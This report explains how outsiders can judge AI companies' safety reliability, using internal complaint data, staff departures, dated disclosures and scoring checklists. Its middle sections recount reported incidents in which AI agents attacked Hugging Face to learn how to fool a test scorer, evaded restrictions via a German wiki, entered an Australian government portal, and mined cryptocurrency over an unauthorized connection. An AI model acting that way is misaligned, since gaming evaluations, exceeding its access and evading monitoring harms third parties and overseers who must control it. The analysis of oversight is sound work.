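The number of complaints inside a company depends on how many problems it has and how willing its staff are to report them. If one company has 50 problems and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 200 and its staff report 20%, both will receive 40 reports.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. In an earlier version of the study, companies with one standard deviation higher use of their reporting systems had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements (Stubben and Welch, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, 2018). The anti-corruption research center U4 notes that companies with more reports also had fewer government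 fines.

Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that employees' willingness to report varies more than the number of problems does, or that managers fix what they hear about. Companies with high discretionary accruals, a common sign of manipulated earnings, used their internal reporting systems less, as did companies whose managers were harder to remove. Heavier use didn't lead to more complaints to regulators, so employees don't seem to have been reporting internally as a first step toward going to regulators.

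None of this proves that a hotline prevents lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage complaints and run companies that people rarely sue. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so has an interest in the result. But NAVEX is right that when executives set a goal of zero reports, a company can meet it by not telling anyone that the hotline exists.

A quiet hotline is only weak evidence about an AI company. If companies with quieter hotlines have about 7% more lawsuits, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.07. Outsiders also usually can't see the figures, as Welch told Financial Advisor magazine. They can still ask a developer how many safety concerns its staff raised last year, how many it confirmed and what it changed as a result. They should worry more if the developer reports no concerns than if it reports sixty.

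### What employee reviews can predict

Millions of employees post anonymous reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Few reviews mention a crime, but many describe impossible targets or managers who ignore rules. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether those complaints predict misconduct.

*Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. It used these words to build a risk score, then tested the score on other companies and years. The study covered more than 4,000 listed companies between 2008 and 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words.

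The score rose before violations and fell while regulators were acting on them. It improved predictions even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations, and it added information beyond the star ratings. It was most useful for predicting violations further ahead, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct. That makes it promising for assessing AI developers, most of which are too young to have much of a record.

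Reader and Gillespie (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Organisational Behaviour in Corporate Scandals*, focused more narrowly on pressure to meet targets. They measured how prominently it featured in 3.8 million words of employee testimony from 218 European companies, and related that to the risk of a scandal. This fits the evidence from injuries and airline accidents that short-term targets lead people to cut corners.

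The score would be hard to apply to AI companies. A word list that predicts unpaid overtime or pollution fines may not predict whether a company will hide a dangerous test result. Reviews of Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba come mostly from people who don't work on frontier models, and a small developer like DeepSeek has too few reviews in English to analyze. Companies can also ask satisfied employees to post reviews. A reader can still look for repeated, specific complaints, such as several engineers in different years describing launch dates that nobody could move.

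### Departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Researchers at AI companies are unusually public about why they leave. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced their departures within about a week in February 2026. One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril." The article describes ethical concern as common to the departures but notes that people's reasons differed.

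Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Coxon accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and said that neither was acting responsibly. He argued that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and that the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake.

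Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as models improve. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening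 its safety and security practices.

Between these two resignations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's October 1 statement that an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

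The researchers deny this. They said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely about safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

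*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes the other two accounts. Wang said that an OpenAI computing error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch and Scorah help whistleblowers in their work, so the article argues for one side, but it gives the researchers' claims in enough detail to check.

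TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the dismissals, according to *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the TechCrunch article. Counting all four departures as one protest would therefore go beyond the evidence.

### How to read a departure

People leave every large company, so a few resignations by safety staff may just be normal turnover. Coxon's departure is informative only because of what he said. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of new employees were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, roughly 11% to 20% leave each year. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so at 11% it would lose about ten people a week.

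An older case shows an abnormal rate of departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at the company working on the safety of future, more general AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Even if a quarter of such a group usually left in a year, the probability of 14 or more out of 30 leaving by chance would be less than 1%. That calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. In May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded one of its main safety teams after both of its leaders quit, which would make others leave whether or not anyone had done anything wrong.

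How much weight an employee's report deserves depends on what that person could see. Robinson's job let him see the safety work behind every major launch he covered, so he is a good witness on whether his team had enough time. Coxon trained models, so he could observe the pace of development but may have known little about what the safety committees discussed. Hubinger leads the work he called inadequate, so he is the best placed of the three to judge Anthropic's technical plans.

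**An employee's claim is stronger evidence when someone can check it.** Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His claim would be much stronger evidence if he had named a corner that Anthropic cut. Robinson's prediction of recurring failures is easier to test, because outsiders can count the failures. The dismissed researchers' claims are the easiest to check, though not by the public. OpenAI's computer logs should show when Wang opened and reported the email, and METR knows what Korbak told it.

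**Independent reports are stronger evidence than repeated ones.** If a credible complaint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two people who noticed the same problem separately give a combined ratio of 2.25, which raises a 10% chance of failure to 20%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the chance rises to about 14%. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote one letter together, so they are not three independent witnesses to OpenAI's culture, but each gives a first-hand account of a separate event.

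Employees' criticism of a company is more likely to be sincere if they gave something up to make it. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options. This is good evidence that he means what he says, though sincere people can still misjudge a company.

A selfish motive doesn't make someone wrong either. Dyck and colleagues credit Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, with exposing one of the frauds in their sample. He tried to profit from what he knew by betting against Dynegy's shares and asking a newspaper for money, and they list revenge as another possible motive.

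| | Access | Can anyone check the claims? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Training of models at two companies | Mostly a judgment about strategy | Gave up stock options |
| Robinson | Safety reports for 12 launches | Partly, by counting later failures | Not public |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Safety research, and contact with METR in Korbak's case | Yes, from logs and METR's records | Lost their jobs |

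Coxon's resignation should barely change an estimate of Anthropic's safety reliability, perhaps by a ratio of 1.1. Hubinger's reply counts both ways, because it confirms that Anthropic lacks a solution to a problem it considers deadly but also suggests that its senior staff can say so in public. Robinson's departure deserves somewhat more weight, perhaps 1.3, because of his role.

### When the company blames a leak

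Companies that dismiss an employee who has raised concerns often say that the person mishandled information. OpenAI gave this reason for the dismissals there, and other AI developers or their owners have given similar ones.

| Company | Disputed case | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024; he says a memo about poor security contributed | Said his security concerns did not lead to the dismissal, which it blamed on a leak |
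| Google | Dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2021 after she criticized its treatment of a colleague | Said she had moved confidential files out of the company |
| Meta | Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security manager, sued in 2025, alleging retaliation for reporting security flaws | Said it had dismissed him for poor performance |
| xAI | Benjamin De Kraker resigned in 2025, saying xAI had told him to delete a post about its models or be fired | Told him the post revealed confidential information, by his account |
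| Alibaba | Dismissed ten employees in 2021 for leaking a colleague's accusation of sexual assault | Treated the leak as a breach of its rules |

Anthropic and DeepSeek have no comparable public case, which for DeepSeek may reflect how little anyone outside knows about it.

The companies' explanation is hard to evaluate because a company could give it whether or not it was punishing a critic. Someone who raises a safety concern often has to share documents to prove it, so a company that wants to punish critics will usually find a broken rule. But AI companies also have real secrets, and a safety researcher who leaks them has broken a reasonable rule. Dyck and colleagues similarly couldn't tell whether dismissed employees who sued had been fired for reporting fraud or had reported it because they were fired.

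OpenAI could separate the two by naming the rule that each researcher broke and showing that it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for the same thing. It could also let somebody independent of management, such as the foundation's safety committee, examine the evidence. This is more important because of the timing. According to Koch and colleagues, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

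No court finding, internal document or admission has established that the OpenAI dismissals were retaliation, so that remains only a credible allegation. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to answer an evaluator's questions, and a future lack of complaints from OpenAI staff would then be less reassuring.

### Exit agreements and company policies

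In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but said that people might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

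In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the hotline as new.

OpenAI withdrew the agreements more than two years ago, so they are weak evidence about the company today, but they are a reason to read little into former employees' silence before then. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

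Published policies let outsiders check what a company promises its staff. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in mid-2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to let staff report violations anonymously and not to use exit terms that discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

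A policy deserves little weight by itself. OpenAI, for example, led other companies in publishing its policy but dismissed three safety researchers a year later. A policy is most useful as a standard for judging a specific case. A reader can check whether it covers contractors, whether a complaint about the chief executive can go straight to the directors, and whether it allows staff to speak to outside evaluators.

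### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors or most other engineers. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

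SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, social media or outside evaluators. Someone in Korbak's position would therefore struggle to rely on it to protect conversations with METR, although other California employment laws might help.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. Directors therefore get the kind of information that Stubben and Welch found useful. The public gets at most the attorney general's annual summary of reports made to the state.

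Other laws cover different people and dangers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed US companies who report securities fraud, so it now applies at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a danger to even one person's health or safety. In the European Union, organizations with at least 50 staff must have an internal reporting channel, as U4 explains.

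Legal protection for whistleblowers may help less than its supporters hope. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample before Sarbanes-Oxley and 13% afterward. With only 26 employee cases in total, the drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the increase the law was meant to produce. Even if a law protects a whistleblower's job, it may not protect their career, and it can't stop colleagues from shunning them. The evidence that anti-retaliation laws reduced workplace injuries is more encouraging. The two findings are compatible, because a worker who feels safe telling a supervisor about a hazard doesn't have to become a public whistleblower.

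### Disagreements over strategy, and critics who stay silent

AI companies can fairly reply that many safety researchers leave because they disagree with the strategy, not because they saw misconduct. For example, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though some former employees also mention personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

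Some safety researchers now criticize Anthropic in similar terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to maintain its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and wants companies to compete on safety.

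Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet would object to working at any frontier company, however honestly it ran its tests. Coxon's complaint is largely of this kind, which is why he directed it at both of his former employers and left the industry. It is a reason to worry about every frontier company, so it belongs in the starting estimate for the whole group. Counting it against Anthropic alone would penalize the company for hiring people who care about the danger.

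A former employee's complaint can distinguish one company from another when it describes something a company promised and didn't do. For example, they might allege that the company released a model before finishing the tests in its safety policy. That would be one of the four failures, and somebody could check the dates, whereas "they are moving too fast" is a view about strategy.

Employees can have financial reasons to keep both kinds of complaint to themselves. An employee with unvested shares loses them by resigning, and one who already owns shares has a reason not to lower their price. Coxon gave up his options, but outsiders never hear from the people who chose to keep theirs. Anthropic's listing has made it easier for its staff to sell their shares. If more of its former employees speak out in 2027, conditions may have become worse, or people who were already worried may now be able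 to afford to say so. The dates of the events they describe would help an outsider tell which.

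## Compare the company's statements with independent records

An outsider can check a company's statements much as they would check a former employee's, by comparing them with dates and documents that the speaker doesn't control. Accounting researchers have tested a simple version of this check, comparing a number that managers can invent with one that is harder to fake.

### Revenue that outgrows the business

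A company that invents sales doesn't need extra staff, shops or floor space to handle them. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) tested whether the resulting gap between revenue and physical size can reveal fraud. The study took companies that the SEC had charged with faking revenue in an annual report and paired each with an honest competitor. It compared how much each company's revenue and physical size had grown from the year before the fraud to the first year of the fraud.

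NC State's *Failing The Sniff Test* compared 110 companies that committed fraud between 1994 and 2002 with 110 competitors. Revenue growth exceeded staff growth by about 20 percentage points at the fraudulent companies and about 4 points at the competitors. A second comparison, with 50 companies in each group, used measures such as retail outlets, hospital visits and factory space. The mismatch still helped to identify the fraudulent companies after the researchers accounted for other known signs of fraud.

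One of the frauds was at Del Global Technologies, which made medical imaging equipment. It reported revenue growth of about 25% for 1997, although its staff had shrunk and it had lost more than a third of its dealers. A competitor, Fischer Imaging, also lost staff and dealers, and its reported revenue fell. An analyst with both annual reports could have asked how Del Global had increased its sales so much with fewer staff and dealers.

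The averages don't show how many honest companies had a gap as wide as 20 points, so they don't give a likelihood ratio. The staff and dealer counts also come from the company's own filings, but outsiders can count shops and dealers themselves.

Staff numbers would be a poor check on an AI company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than its staff, so this check would flag the company even if its accounts were accurate. Purchases of computing power are a better comparison, because an AI company can't serve more customers without more computing power.

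The same method works for a safety promise about something countable. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the responsible team's work, that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had just disbanded the team, though the four years weren't over. Outsiders couldn't settle whether OpenAI was keeping its promise without figures on how it used its computers.

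### What executives' words give away

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for signs of lying in the way executives discuss results with stock analysts. They processed 29,663 transcripts of US companies' calls between September 2003 and May 2007. They labeled a call deceptive if the company later restated the results discussed and the restatement was serious enough. This assumes the executives knew the results were false, and some may not have.

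The strictest definition of a deceptive call required an enforcement release, and 275 of the 16,032 calls with a finance chief met it. A statistical model then classified the calls as deceptive or not using 19 features of the finance chief's speech, such as its length and the number of negative words.

The model scored a deceptive call higher than a truthful one 67% of the time for finance chiefs and 63% of the time for chief executives, compared with 50% for guessing. At a cutoff that flagged about a tenth of the finance chiefs' calls, it flagged 27% of the deceptive ones and 9.7% of the truthful ones. The likelihood ratio is 2.8, between the F-score's ratios at its loosest and strictest cutoffs. But deceptive calls were so rare that about 95% of the flagged calls were truthful.

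Deceptive executives used more phrases like "everybody knows". They also said less about shareholder value, perhaps because they feared shareholders would quote them in a lawsuit. Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often.

These cues would be misleading at AI companies. The list of extremely positive words includes "careful" and any word beginning with "secur", which are common in honest discussion of AI safety. Altman and Dario Amodei often warn of catastrophe, so a measure that treats anxious words as a sign of honesty would rate them as truthful. Press officers also write many of a company's safety statements and can edit out telltale phrases. An outsider will usually learn more by checking a statement's claims than by studying its tone.

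### Theranos and claims nobody could test

The blood-testing company Theranos made claims that outsiders had almost no way to check. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014, although it had published almost no data in scientific journals and, as a private company, filed no public accounts.

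Independent records later contradicted Theranos's claims. In October 2015, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Federal inspectors then found serious problems at its California laboratory. According to the SEC, Theranos also falsely told investors that the US military was using its technology in Afghanistan. An investor could have checked that claim with the military. In 2022, a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients.

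Secrecy alone is weak evidence of deception, because honest startups protect their inventions too. It is more worrying when a company makes a specific public claim and refuses every test that could disprove it. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but the model that led the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only.

### Records an AI company doesn't control

| What the company claims | Record to compare it with | Main weakness |
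|---|---|---|
| It disclosed an incident promptly | The victim's own report | Victims may not know who attacked them |
| Its account of an incident is accurate | Outside evaluators' findings | The company may decide what they can see |
| It follows the law | Regulators' files | Often confidential, or years late |
| It has kept its safety rules | Archived copies of its policies | They show the wording, not the conduct |
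| It tests models before release | Release dates and the dates of promised tests | A report can come out long after the tests ended |

These records are rarely fully independent. OpenAI asked the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity and conversations with staff. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited the review to events between July 7 and July 13, which left out the days when it discovered its own role.

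### When the public learned of OpenAI's agent incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned of several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some of which had happened earlier.

Most of the July and August dates come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which takes many of them from OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the wiki, and Ortutay covers the Australian case. The October entry comes from *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026).

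| Date in 2026 | Event | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI agents leave more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki | Outside researchers, in September |
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal for health statistics | Australia's prime minister, in September |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on July 16 |
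| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI, in August |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI gets an internal alert, then finds evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI, in August |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | OpenAI |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the activity behind the attack began in May | OpenAI |
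| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | All three |
| Early September | OpenAI acknowledges the wiki activity after news coverage | OpenAI |
| September 25 | OpenAI says its agents had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services | OpenAI |
| October 5 | The Wikimedia Foundation says agents it attributes to OpenAI edited its wikis and attacked a note-taking tool | Wikimedia Foundation |

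OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack but quick to disclose it. Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found the evidence four days later and accepted responsibility the next day. It later conceded that it could have responded sooner by acting on some early signals. However, the dates when OpenAI received the alert and found the evidence come from its own account, because the outside review stopped at July 13.

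The July 21 statement from OpenAI (2026) makes the company look more alert than the full timeline does. In it, OpenAI said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That matches the later report, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Outsiders couldn't work this out for a while. Fortune (2026) reported that, as late as July 24, neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

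OpenAI's silence about the German wiki incident is harder to defend. The site's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages in June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the activity and hadn't disclosed it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed silent for several weeks.

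OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack compromised both companies' systems. It said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI had previously reported misalignment in research and in safety notes on its models. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said this approach changed in 2026 because misalignment had begun to affect the outside world in new ways.

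That plausibly explains the delay but does little to excuse it. Someone had to clean up the wiki however OpenAI classified the problem. If a company can choose between a category with a disclosure deadline and one without, outsiders should ask who makes that choice and whether anyone reviews it.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on time under the 15-day rule for serious incidents. The wiki case probably counts as late disclosure, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents and seems to have known for more than 15 days. Whether the Australian case was disclosed late depends on when OpenAI found out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long to reveal it, while OpenAI said only that its models had done things it didn't intend. The government said nobody's personal information was exposed. For now, this case counts as a credible allegation.

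Outsiders were the first to reveal four of the cases with named victims: Hugging Face, the wiki, the Australian portal and Wikimedia. OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had interacted with US government websites, including the SEC's, and said it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

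This count is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because its case summaries leave out the victims' names. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

### How well the critics' case holds up

Koch and colleagues cite these incidents as reasons not to take OpenAI's word. They are right that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it, but by OpenAI's own timeline it didn't know yet, so it would not have been hiding anything. Their claim that OpenAI kept another incident quiet until outsiders found it is stronger, because the news coverage supports it and OpenAI disputes only how to classify the incident. Altman has also conceded some delay, saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

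They also say that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Their source is a social media post by one of those members, Pat Ryan, so the claim remains an allegation until OpenAI's correspondence with Congress becomes public.

Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. In a July statement, the company promised a technical report "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026, archived copy), and it published one on August 26. Ortutay reports that in September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

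### Comparable checks on other companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have all admitted that their models hacked outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. The security startup Irregular ran the tests at Google and Meta, and said Meta's case involved a fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Since the incidents share a contractor and partly share a cause, they are weak evidence of which company is more careless, and it is more useful to compare how each one became public.

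**Anthropic** reported its hacks of three organizations before the other two companies reported theirs, which counts in its favor. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* suggests that Anthropic's first account was incomplete.

Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfigured test. Its announcement came a week after Anthropic's, so Meta may have spoken because the fault was already public.

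**Google DeepMind's** Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Whether the disclosure was late under the 15-day rule depends on when Google learned of the hacks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, describing it as experimental, and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google had promised the US government in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. The late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, but it left early users without the results.

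xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model. This is the clearest missed commitment in the group because xAI set the date itself.

**DeepSeek** needs a different test because it has made few safety promises that an outsider could check. In a paper published in Nature in September 2025, it rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as roughly comparable to that of a 2024 OpenAI model. Later that month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreak, a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. The two results don't directly conflict, because they came from different tests and used different comparison models. The US agency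 also belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, so an evaluator from a third country could help settle how safe R1 is.

In a technical paper published at the end of 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that an AI agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. They disclosed this voluntarily, which counts in Alibaba's favor, although few customers or regulators would look for an incident report in a technical paper.

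### Broken promises, revised promises and honest errors

xAI's missed deadline is a broken promise, though a minor one compared with releasing a model before finishing the promised tests.

A company revises a promise openly when it announces the change before acting on it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It published the new policy and argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued. Nobody was deceived, so this isn't a failure under the definition used for broken commitments. It is still evidence about safety reliability, because the promise was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. A revision deserves more weight if it comes just before the old rule would have delayed a model.

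Companies can also revise a promise without drawing attention to it. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, former employee Steven Adler noticed that it had narrowed a commitment to test customized versions of its models without mentioning this in its list of changes. Readers can find such changes by comparing archived copies line by line. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days, which should make quiet revisions rarer.

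An honest error is a false statement that the company believed at the time. In July, OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and it gave METR and Redwood the data they used to correct those findings. An error like this should barely count against a company, unless its errors repeatedly make it look better than it was.

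Many statements are too vague for a company to violate. Koch and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race toward AI that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. The contrast is embarrassing, but the release didn't break a commitment because Pachocki had only expressed a wish.

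### What the Federal Trade Commission could add

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may eventually produce better records than any of these. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies.

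An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC generally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential, so outsiders may learn almost nothing if it closes the inquiry without acting. If it sues or settles, it will normally publish a complaint that identifies the statements it considers deceptive. Such a complaint would be the closest equivalent so far to an enforcement release about AI safety.

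An outsider with a file of a company's dated promises could compare them with a regulator's account of what the company did next. For example, Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2012 to an FTC order over its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order, though a settlement is not a court finding.

FTC records might still omit misleading statements to outside evaluators, because the agency's deception cases usually concern what a company tells consumers.

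### Why a candid company can look worse

Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents in a year and discloses all of them. Another has 20 and discloses two, and outsiders discover three more. The public would know of 10 incidents at the first company and five at the second, so a simple count would make the second company look safer even though it had twice as many incidents.

A better measure is the share of known incidents that the company revealed before anyone else did, which is 100% at the first company and 40% at the second. But the second company would also score 100% if outsiders hadn't found those three incidents. The measure works only where victims, researchers and journalists are looking for incidents, and in 2026 they scrutinized OpenAI much more closely than xAI or DeepSeek.

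## Combine the signs into a judgement

An outsider who has checked a company's board, finances, leader, staff and public statements will have a dozen or more conflicting signs. Consultants, ratings firms and insurers have combined such signs into a single verdict for decades, and their record suggests how well this might work for AI companies.

### Argenti's checklist for collapse

In the 1976 book *Corporate Collapse*, the British management consultant John Argenti argued that companies fail in a sequence in which defects in management lead to mistakes, and the mistakes eventually produce symptoms. The A-score is a checklist based on this theory. For each item, an assessor gives either all the points or none.

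| Group | Items and points | Danger mark |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Poor response to change 15; autocratic chief executive 8; same person as chair and chief executive 4; no budgets 3; no cash plans 3; no costing system 3; passive board 2; directors' skills too narrow 2; weak finance director 2; too few capable managers 1 | 10 out of 43 |
| Mistakes | Too much debt 15; growth faster than the company can fund 15; one project big enough to sink the company 15 | Above 15 out of 45 |
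| Symptoms | Worsening financial ratios 4; creative accounting 4; other signs, such as low morale 3; signs of imminent collapse 1 | None |
| Total | | Above 25 out of 100 |

Some summaries, such as *Argenti's A score*, put the maximum score for defects at 45. The exact total matters little, because Argenti chose the points by judgment after studying failures, not by calculation from data.

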